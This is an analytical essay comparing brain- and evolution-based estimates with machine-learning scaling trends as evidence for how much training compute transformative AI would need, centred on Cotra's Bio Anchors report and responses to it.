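# Brains and evolution versus machine-learning trends as evidence for how much compute transformative AI needs

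## What is being estimated, and the two ways of estimating it

For more than a decade, developers who used more computation to train AI systems have generally ended up with more capable ones. Forecasters have therefore tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Some base their estimates on how much computation a human brain does, how much it does between birth and adulthood, or how much all animal brains have done since neurons first evolved. Others use measurements of how machine-learning performance improves as training runs grow, and extend the trend until it reaches a level that would count as transformative.

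The fullest example of the biological method is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. People in the field call it Bio Anchors, after the six hypotheses it combines, each starting from a quantity taken from the brain, a human lifetime, the genome or evolution. The clearest example of the trend method is the Direct Approach (2023), which derives a compute estimate from how well language models predict text.

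### Transformative AI, and a model to stand in for it

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described this effect in economic terms, saying that the economy would grow ten times as fast and double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 as it does now. The definition concerns only effects, so it leaves open whether the system is one program or many, and whether it has feelings.

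Nobody can directly count the operations needed for an effect on the world, so Cotra instead considered a single trained model that would transform the economy if people ran many copies of it. She pictured a virtual worker that could do remote work about as well and as cheaply as a human, though she thought a somewhat less capable model might be enough. This substitution can mislead in either direction. Many specialised models together might transform the economy before anyone can train one model that would do it alone, which would make the estimate too high. Or developers might be able to afford the computation but lack the necessary data or training environments, in which case computation alone would not be enough.

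In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky more specifically means AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. A 2022 summary of Bio Anchors by the research organisation Epoch AI suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same anchors under a somewhat different definition. That seems right, and it is a little uncomfortable, since it means the definition hardly affects the calculation. The definition matters more to someone who extrapolates performance, because they have to name the score at which a model becomes transformative.

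### FLOP and the compute requirement

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.27. FLOP measure an amount of computation, like litres of water, while FLOP per second measure a rate, like litres per minute. Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that adds up to about 10^24 FLOP.

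Developers train a neural network to do something they could not program directly. The network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. The training program feeds the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters so that the next output will be slightly better. It repeats this millions or billions of times. A larger network needs more operations per example and usually more examples, so its training compute grows for both reasons. Running the finished network once takes far less compute than training it, but the two amounts are linked, as Joe Carlsmith notes in his report on brain computation for Open Philanthropy. Without that link, an estimate of the brain's speed would be of little use for estimating training compute.

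The compute requirement is the total FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of a stated year. It covers the training run that produces the finished model, but not the earlier experiments or test-time compute, which is the computation the finished model uses when it answers, for instance on long reasoning. Leaving out test-time compute matters more than it did in 2020. A developer who uses a lot of it may need a smaller training run, and a single training figure can't show that tradeoff.

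The numbers vary so widely that they are easiest to compare as powers of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Epoch AI gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM, Google's 2022 model. The biological figures below are Cotra's. The last column shows how long each computation would take on a machine that could train GPT-3 in one second.

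| FLOP | What it measures | Time, if GPT-3 takes one second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Training GPT-3 | 1 second |
| 10^24 | A human brain over 32 years | 10 seconds |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | Training PaLM | 25 seconds |
| 10^31 to 10^38 | Training a network somewhat larger than a human brain | 3 years to 32 million years |
| 10^41 | All animal brains since the first neurons | 32 billion years |

Cotra told Filan that her model's answer spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.

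### Loss, scaling laws and effective compute

The trend method usually measures performance by loss, which is how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, on average. For example, a language model might be given the
words "She opened the front door with her", where the next word is "key". If the model gave "key" a probability of 80%, its loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.8, or about 0.22 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If it gave "key" 1%, the loss is about 4.6 nats. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens, which are words or fragments of words, in text it never saw in training. Lower is better, but no predictor can reach zero, because the same words can be continued in different ways. This sentence could also have ended with "elbow". Researchers call the part of the loss that no predictor could remove irreducible, and the rest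 reducible.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats loss and perplexity as equivalent measures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, since perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Comparing models on either measure makes sense only if they are scored on the same text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) could compare 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* because the company had scored all of them on one fixed sample of its own code.

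Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of data. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A compute requirement taken from a loss curve therefore covers only pretraining, and a forecaster still has to add the FLOP of the later stage or argue that it can be left out.

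A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the training compute. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the reducible loss. Researchers fit the formula to completed training runs and use it to predict the loss of larger runs that are still too expensive.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is slightly misleading, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the gain may come from better training data, and less than people assume from new algorithms. Estimates of its speed vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the standard study found a roughly threefold annual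 fall in the pretraining compute needed for a given capability between 2012 and 2023. The post's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which also covers later training stages, gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI collected estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and its best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

A compute requirement therefore has to specify the year of the algorithms it assumes. If algorithmic progress cuts the requirement threefold a year, five years of progress cut it by a factor of about 240, and at tenfold a year they cut it by a factor of 100,000. Estimates for 2020 and 2025 algorithms can differ by several orders of magnitude even when they are based on the same view of how hard the problem is.

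Effective compute is the usual measure for comparing training runs from different years. It is a run's physical FLOP multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. A run of 10^25 FLOP with algorithms 100 times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. This conversion assumes that the gain is the same for runs of every size. Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt this, since some improvements seem to help large runs much more than small ones.

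### What compute-based forecasts share

Forecasters who want a date set the requirement against what a developer could bring to bear. A transformative model comes within reach in the first year when

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ compute requirement with 2020 algorithms

Forecasters can count algorithmic progress either as a yearly increase in developers' effective compute or as a yearly fall in the compute required. Both methods give the same date, as long as forecasters don't count the progress twice.

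The terms on the left are trends in prices, budgets and efficiency, and a forecaster can use the same trends however they estimate the requirement on the right. The Direct Approach and Bio Anchors treat these trends in much the same way but differ in how they estimate the requirement.

The left side also determines how much we can infer about the requirement from an arrival date. In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's forecast, spending doubles every two years after 2025 (up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP), the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. Together, these make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, so an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by about two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten reports later figures under which physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year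 and algorithms improved threefold, for a combined growth of nearly elevenfold. At that pace, the same error moves the date by about one year. Dates are therefore an imprecise test of requirements, and a forecast can miss its date badly because of the left side alone.

All of this assumes that compute is the limiting factor. Epoch AI offers some evidence for that: many successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute, and by 2022 training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. The contrast looks weaker today, because the 44-fold figure came from image recognition and later estimates show much faster progress for language models. Karnofsky worries that, whatever their computing budget, developers may find it prohibitively hard to design training that gives a model an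 enormous number of tries at the task that matters, such as doing original science. That objection applies equally to both methods, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other.

### The two inferences

The biological method comes down to four premises.

- B1. Researchers can put a number on something biological that produced human intelligence: the brain's FLOP per second, the FLOP of a lifetime or of evolution, or the information in the genome.
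- B2. A model with roughly the abilities of a human worker would be transformative once people ran many copies of it.
- B3. With the algorithms of the stated year, engineers would need the biological quantity multiplied by some factor that forecasters can estimate.
- B4. Where the biological quantity fixes only the size of the model, measured relations between model size and training data supply the rest of the training total.

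If these hold, the compute requirement lies somewhere near the number that comes out.

Most of the judgement goes into B3. Cotra introduces each anchor as something to "assume on priors" and then adjusts it for the state of machine learning in 2020. For the human lifetime anchor, she starts from 10^24 FLOP and raises it by about three orders of magnitude, a shift she calls somewhat arbitrary. Her critics mostly did not dispute these adjustments. She told Filan that they argued over which anchor to believe, with some thinking a lifetime's worth of computation would be enough and others thinking it would take at least as much as evolution used.

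The trend method also needs four.

- T1. Across the training runs that researchers have measured, performance improves with compute along a regular curve.
- T2. The curve keeps its shape for runs many orders of magnitude larger.
- T3. The curve still applies when developers change the architecture, the data or the training method, or else forecasters can correct for the change.
- T4. Some point on the performance scale marks a transformative model, and forecasters can locate it.

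The requirement is then the compute at which the curve reaches that point.

T4 is the premise that deterred Cotra from extrapolating AI's progress. When Filan asked why she had not done so, she answered that nobody agrees on what to plot. She had heard both that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away, and that vision, hearing, language and motor control were solved and only had to be combined. Loss resolves part of this disagreement, since anyone with the model and the text can compute it. But loss alone doesn't show what level would be "transformative", so the Direct Approach has to argue for a threshold, based on how long a model's writing could pass for a human's.

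### Why "bottom-up" and "top-down" are loose labels

Either method can be described as bottom-up or top-down. The biological method is bottom-up in that it adds up small parts, some 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second, with each firing worth perhaps one to ten FLOP. It is also top-down, because it starts from a finished human mind and works back to the compute required. Extrapolation from performance is top-down in that it starts from what whole systems can do, but it also works from the bottom up by fitting a curve to small training runs and extending it to larger ones.

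Both methods start from a measured quantity and get to transformative AI through steps that nobody has measured. The brain-based method starts from synapse counts and relies on B2 and B3, while the trend-based method starts from recorded losses and relies on T2 to T4. Neither set of steps can yet be checked against a real case, because no model has had an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. The two methods are also less independent than their names suggest. B4 is itself a machine-learning trend, and the three anchors that rely on it most, those for brain-sized neural networks, have 65% of the weight in Bio Anchors by Epoch AI's count.

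## Estimates from the human brain and a human lifetime

The simplest biological estimate multiplies the brain's computing speed by the time a person takes to become a capable adult. The time is easy to measure, but estimating the speed is much harder because neurons don't add and multiply floating-point numbers. It requires deciding how many FLOP would be equivalent to what neurons do.

Cotra took her figure for the brain's computing speed from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, assuming the right software was already available. He did not try to find the minimum. He compared the problem to planning a bridge with only one existing bridge to study. You can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but a cleverer design might need far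 fewer.

Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He warns that the experts were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates.

### Counting spikes

Neurons signal to each other with short electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass between neurons at junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's main method is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and assign a number of FLOP to each arrival. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second.

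Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per neuron per second, which would raise the total at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith prefers the lower rate because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites Lennie (2003), who calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

The number of FLOP needed to model each spike is less certain. In the simplest picture, an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can model that with one addition, which is one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case something more complicated happens, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. He gets the same range for computing whether neurons fire, allowing between 100 and a million FLOP per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons.

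The brain also learns, by changing the strengths of synapses, and uses various other signals, such as those from non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith's best guess is that both fit within the same compute budget, partly because many of these processes are slower than spikes. He is less sure about learning, and the lifetime estimate depends on it because that estimate is meant to cover the compute used in a lifetime of learning.

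Many other researchers have published similar numbers, but Carlsmith points out that their agreement isn't very reassuring. Most of them also multiplied synapses by firing rates, so if that approach is wrong, their estimates are wrong too.

### Three other methods

A second method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. Carlsmith describes two versions in his summary of the report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). One uses the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the retina's computation at 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Scaling up to the whole brain by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use multiplies this by 10^3 to 10^6, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

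But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Deep neural networks that predict its output in more detail need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain. The two estimates based on the retina therefore give ranges that don't overlap.

The other version compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes about 10^10 FLOP per second. Carlsmith then guesses how much of the visual cortex works on this task and how much more compute the classifier would need to be as good as a person, though he calls these guesses "very made-up". In his middle case, the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain and the classifier needs 100 times more compute, which implies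 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Other guesses widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17.

The third method uses physics to estimate an upper limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second if each operation erased a single bit, or about 10^19 with the circuits that current chips use for multiplication. This isn't a strict limit, because a computer can in theory do complicated calculations with very few erasures. Still, several of the experts were confident that matching the brain would take far less compute.

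The last method estimates the brain's compute from how quickly it moves information. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain's message traffic with that of supercomputers, which perform about 500 to 600 FLOP for each such message, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single graphics chip of the time, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP per second or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

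He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21. The central range of 10^13 to 10^17 rests mostly on the spike count. The other methods are too imprecise to change that range much, but they make a far higher answer less plausible.

### Single neurons as deep networks

The one-FLOP picture treats a neuron as simply adding up its inputs. Real neurons receive those inputs on branches called dendrites, which can combine them in more complicated ways. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, takes an artificial network of at least two layers. Beniaguev and colleagues later used a network with about ten million parameters to try to predict a detailed simulation of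 such a neuron millisecond by millisecond.

That would suggest the low estimates are too low. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, imitating a neuron takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and imitating 10^11 neurons takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith knew of an early version of this work and mentioned that it could imply about 10^21 FLOP per second.

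Much of that compute came from the choice of network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with internal variables that fade slowly, as many quantities in a real neuron do. With about 8,000 parameters, it predicted the same simulated neuron's spikes to the accuracy that Beniaguev's group had considered good enough. It needed 18 million FLOP for half a second of activity, or roughly 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second for 10^11 neurons. That is about 500 times less than the earlier estimate, but still about 40 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

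Even this may be too high. More than half of the compute does not depend on how many parameters the model has, and seems to come from updating all 1,278 inputs every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. But the classic simplified neuron, which adds up its inputs and lets the total leak away, did clearly worse on the same data. It scored 0.91, against 0.99 for the new model, on a measure of spike prediction where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

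Neurons also differ in how hard they are to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size imitate human pyramidal neurons less accurately than rat ones, partly because the human cells have larger and more complex dendrites. But in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, a model that simply added up its inputs reproduced the behavior of a simulated granule cell of the cerebellum with 95% accuracy. Granule cells are the most numerous neurons in the brain, so multiplying the compute needed for a pyramidal neuron by 10^11 overstates the total. Nobody has shown that human abilities depend on the exact millisecond at which each neuron fires, either. If they don't, a machine can leave out most of this detail.

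Recent work has mostly stayed near Carlsmith's numbers. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) assumes about two FLOP per spike per synapse and about five spikes a second, which would put a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 and finds estimates from 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature, while *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes 10^15 from Carlsmith. The range is far wider for copying a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) quotes 10^15 to 10^30 from a 2008 study, because a copy might have to include much more of the biology. Transformative AI only needs the brain's abilities, so the lower numbers are the relevant ones.

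### From a speed to a lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain performs in its first 32 years, or 10^9 seconds. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^24 FLOP. Stopping at age 18 would lower the estimate by less than a factor of two, while changing the assumed speed would matter much more.

| Basis for the brain's speed | FLOP per second | FLOP over a billion seconds |
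|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | 10^22 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| High end of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Every neuron at the cost found by Spieler and colleagues | 4 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Every neuron as a ten-million-parameter network | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^30 |

Even if a human lifetime was the right anchor, Cotra didn't think engineers using 2020 methods could train a transformative model with 10^24 FLOP, so she multiplied that figure by a thousand to get a median of 10^27 FLOP.

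Her first reason was that the models of the time needed much more data than a person gets. She also expected a model less efficient than the brain to use more FLOP for each second of experience and, because it would be larger, to need more seconds of experience. Elsewhere in the report she assumes a model that uses ten times the brain's FLOP per second. If it also needed 100 lifetimes of data, the total would be 1,000 times the anchor, which is one way to arrive at her figure.

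Her third reason came from Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The artificial versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought a lifetime of learning was more like making a brain than running one. Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations, for instance about faces or the edges of objects. Researchers would have to build these into a model by trial and error or let the model learn them.

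She then ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10^27, which moved the median to about 10^28. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP for around $1 million. She argued that if a little more compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have bought that much. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

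### Is experience the same as training data?

To compare training data with human experience, Cotra converted tokens to time using reading speed. At about three tokens a second, a person who read without a break for 32 years would read about three billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, the equivalent of 100 of these 32-year lifetimes. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, played for the equivalent of 200.

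Nobody reads continuously for 32 years, so the real gap in language is wider. Someone who read and listened for two hours a day would take in a twelfth as much, and GPT-3's training would then equal about 1,200 people's experience of language. But people also learn by seeing, hearing and handling objects, which GPT-3 did not do, and it is not obvious how many tokens that experience equals.

A system that needs more data doesn't necessarily need more compute. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain performs about 3 × 10^14 FLOP in the time it takes to read one token. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 10^12 FLOP per token, which is about 300 times less than the brain. The brain's lifetime total is therefore only about three times GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred times as many tokens as a person could read in that time. Cotra's adjustment follows only if a transformative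 model has to be as large as a brain and also need as much data as GPT-3 did.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, makes a narrower comparison. The commenter estimates that the parts of the cortex that handle language perform 10^13 FLOP per second, or 10^22 FLOP over a lifetime, compared with 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3. The commenter suggests that the brain uses extra computation to get by on less data. Byrnes doubts that those parts of the cortex and a language model compute the same thing. GPT-3 also couldn't use language as well as an adult, so the thirtyfold gap understates the brain's advantage.

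What a newborn starts with also complicates the lifetime estimate. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, recounts its author's 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, the measures of error that learning tries to reduce. Different cost functions might train different parts of the cortex, so that an animal learns what it needs to survive. If so, a baby could know very little and still have a great advantage over a blank network, because its inborn cost functions guide its learning. The lifetime estimate leaves out whatever it took to produce them. To make up for that omission, engineers might need more computation or years of human work on better training signals.

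### Byrnes's case for a lower figure

In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that the lifetime anchor deserves more attention if these assumptions hold: human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm, that algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, people could understand it though nobody does yet, and researchers will eventually work it out. Byrnes explores what would follow from these assumptions but says he doesn't exactly believe all of them.

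If the assumptions are true, several of Cotra's objections become weak. The amount of data that deep networks need would be little evidence of how much an algorithm that learns as people do would need. It also wouldn't be strange that no company had already trained a transformative model for a few million dollars, because a company can't run an algorithm that no one has discovered.

Byrnes also thinks Cotra penalised computers twice for being worse engineered than brains. Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into computer operations. At a rough efficiency of 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, 10^15 FLOP per second takes 200 kilowatts, so the computer already uses 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Making it another 1,000 times worse, because artefacts are generally worse than organs, would count the same disadvantage again.

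This is persuasive about hardware. But Cotra's adjustment also covers the possibility that artificial learning algorithms learn less from each experience than the brain does, which Carlsmith's conversion doesn't account for. Byrnes can ignore this possibility only because he assumes that engineers will have the brain's algorithm, or something close to it.

Byrnes goes further and suggests that a machine would need less computation than the brain. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, some circuits of neurons produce a rhythm by sending activity around a loop. A programmer who understood the purpose of a 30-neuron loop could replace it with one line of code for a sine wave. Byrnes calls it plausible, meaning a chance above about 25%, that training such a system would cost less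 than $10 million.

*Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* puts the computation needed to run a human-level system at no more than 10^14 FLOP per second. Over a billion seconds that comes to 10^23 FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3's training took. A 2025 update adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced the console perfectly struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, while less exact ones had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines. This is good evidence that exact simulation is wasteful, but not that a copy can use less compute than the original, because even the less exact programs needed a processor about eight times as fast as the console's.

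The researcher known as davidad, whom Carlsmith also interviewed, estimates about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, against Byrnes's guess of about one. His figure is high because it includes learning. He imagines each compartment of a neuron as having around ten quantities that affect one another and change about 100 times a second. With 10^14 synapses, that makes 10^17 FLOP per second, or 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime. He says his estimate would be a lot lower for a brain that only had to use what it already knew. This seems to me a stronger objection to a low estimate of lifetime compute than to a low estimate of the compute needed to run a thinking machine, because the slow chemistry that such a machine might leave out could be part of how a brain learns.

 

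In other replies to the same post, commenters question whether ordinary chips could do the computation so cheaply. Graphics chips reach their advertised speeds by multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. One commenter estimates that running a brain model in that dense form would take about 10^17 FLOP per second, and that fetching 10^14 synapse values from memory would take about 100 gaming chips. Byrnes answers that a programmer who understood the algorithm wouldn't need a virtual synapse for every real one. The disagreement is again about how much of the brain's machinery exists only because evolution had to build with neurons.

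The biggest weakness is the assumptions. A commenter on *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* asked why anyone should expect the brain's algorithm to be simple enough for people to understand, or expect researchers to find it before another approach succeeds. Byrnes replied that he had argued only for what follows from the assumptions.

Training PaLM took more than 10^24 FLOP in 2022, yet the model didn't transform the economy. This is evidence against the unadjusted lifetime figure for deep networks of that year, but not against Byrnes's estimate, which is for an algorithm that PaLM didn't use. Anyone who adopts the lifetime figure for his reasons therefore also needs to estimate when researchers will discover that algorithm, and the brain's speed and the length of childhood don't help with that estimate.

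## Estimates from evolution and the genome

The evolution anchor is meant to include what the lifetime estimate leaves out, by adding up the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons. The genome anchor instead treats the DNA produced by natural selection as a compact description of a brain.

### Adding up every animal brain

Cotra multiplied three numbers: how long animals with neurons have existed, how many were alive at any one time, and how fast their nervous systems computed. She dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the other two numbers, she treated the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm.

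10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second each = 10^41 FLOP

The 10^4 comes to about one operation per second for each of the 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*, the best-studied nematode.

Treating every animal as a worm is reasonable because worms are numerous enough to make up for their small brains. The table below uses Cotra's figures, except for the human population before farming, which Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) puts at fewer than ten million.

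| Animals | Number alive | FLOP per second each | FLOP per second together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| People today | 7 × 10^9 | 10^15 | 7 × 10^24 |
| People before farming | 10^7 | 10^15 | 10^22 |

A human brain does 10^11 times as much computation as a nematode's nervous system. But before farming began there were about 10^14 nematodes for each person, so nematodes together did about a thousand times as much computation as all humans.

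Insects are closer to nematodes in total neurons. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that 10^19 insects would have 10^24 neurons if each had as many as a fruit fly, though most have far fewer. At about 300 neurons each, 10^21 nematodes have 3 × 10^23. Either group could have more, so Astral Codex Ten overstates the case when it confirms that all animals other than nematodes are a rounding error.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) uses different factors, 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP per second, and gets Cotra's total of 10^41. The 2026 retrospective on the same blog gives 10^45 for what it describes as the same calculation, which appears to be a slip.

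Shulman and Bostrom's own figure looks very different, partly because it is a speed rather than a total. They estimated that simulating 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. Over the year, that is between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end seems to be a mistake, because their simplest neuron model needs about one FLOP per second, so the speed should be at least 10^34 FLOP per second and the total at least 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

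Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand, but she centred her evolution estimate on the raw total of 10^41, even though she thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways. She calls leaving the total unadjusted an easy fudge to make up for what she left out, such as the cells that preceded true neurons. In the smallest animals, simulating the DNA might also take more computation than simulating the few neurons. The figure is therefore closer to an estimate of the computation evolution used than of what engineers would need.

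### How much of it was needed?

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and intelligence only sometimes helps with that. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of the selection also acted on other traits, such as defences against parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers who avoided this waste might reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they found no good way to choose between those numbers. Cotra adds that animal populations were as large as their surroundings could support, which was probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

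There is some evidence that engineers can do much better than evolution. Cotra points out that machine-learning systems had already made good progress on recognising objects and controlling movement, with far less computation than those abilities took to evolve. Training AlphaStar took less computation than the worms in her estimate use in one second. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 review by Ahuja and Schmidt, makes the same comparison with GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or as much as the worms use in two seconds. These comparisons are good evidence that 10^41 FLOP is too high for many abilities, but weaker evidence about whatever part of human intelligence was hardest to evolve.

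Another objection is that most of the worms were not human ancestors. It is hard to see how the computation of a nematode living in the soil 50 million years ago helped to produce a human brain. Alexander says much the same about Australia's marsupials. The best reply is that in the earliest period, human ancestors were part of a population of small worms. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was, according to Shulman and Bostrom, a tiny wormlike creature.

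That reply doesn't justify counting the worms that have lived since then. Suppose only the last ten million years mattered, with ten million apes or early humans alive at a time, each with a brain as fast as a modern person's. The total would be about 3 × 10^36 FLOP, more than 10,000 times less than Cotra's estimate. But that total leaves out the evolution of an ape's brain, which may be most of the problem. Excluding the worms requires choosing when the relevant history began, and that choice can change the total by several orders of magnitude.

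Astral Codex Ten replies that the worms hardly affect Cotra's forecast, because her highest and lowest anchors cancel out and removing them barely changes it. This may support the forecast, but it doesn't make 10^41 a better estimate.

### The cost of an environment

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counted only the computation needed to simulate brains. A computer that re-ran evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, because how their neurons fire depends on what they see, smell and touch. Sempere compares this with training a program to play Go, which requires keeping track of the board. Tracking the board takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet could take an enormous amount.

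Sempere wasn't sure how detailed the simulated world would have to be. His low example was the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and his high one was a simulation of the whole Earth as detailed as current models of the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the necessary hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 for an atmospheric model. Both are negligible next to 10^41. But 10^21 worms wouldn't fit into one Minecraft world, and giving each worm its own copy would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt also cite a blogger's estimate of 10^60 FLOP. The blogger allowed one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people, then multiplied by a million to cover other life and its surroundings.

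Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could test abstract reasoning directly, and might need less computation than the brains inside it. This is plausible, but using such a world would mean guessing what evolution could have done with less, instead of measuring what it did. Ahuja and Schmidt stopped looking for the simplest sufficient environment after about 15 hours, partly for this reason.

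It is also unclear whether Cotra's hypothesis requires a simulation. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, pointed out that she may only have meant that engineers' methods would be about as efficient as natural selection. In that case 10^41 is a guess about efficiency, and we don't have to add the compute needed to simulate a planet.

### Whether humans were lucky

Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one in a million of the planets that have animals. The inhabitants of such a planet would still see that evolution had produced them, and they might conclude that a single run of evolution, at 10^41 FLOP, is enough to produce intelligence. Someone re-running evolution would need a million attempts on average, or 10^47 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, because intelligent observers exist only where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens.

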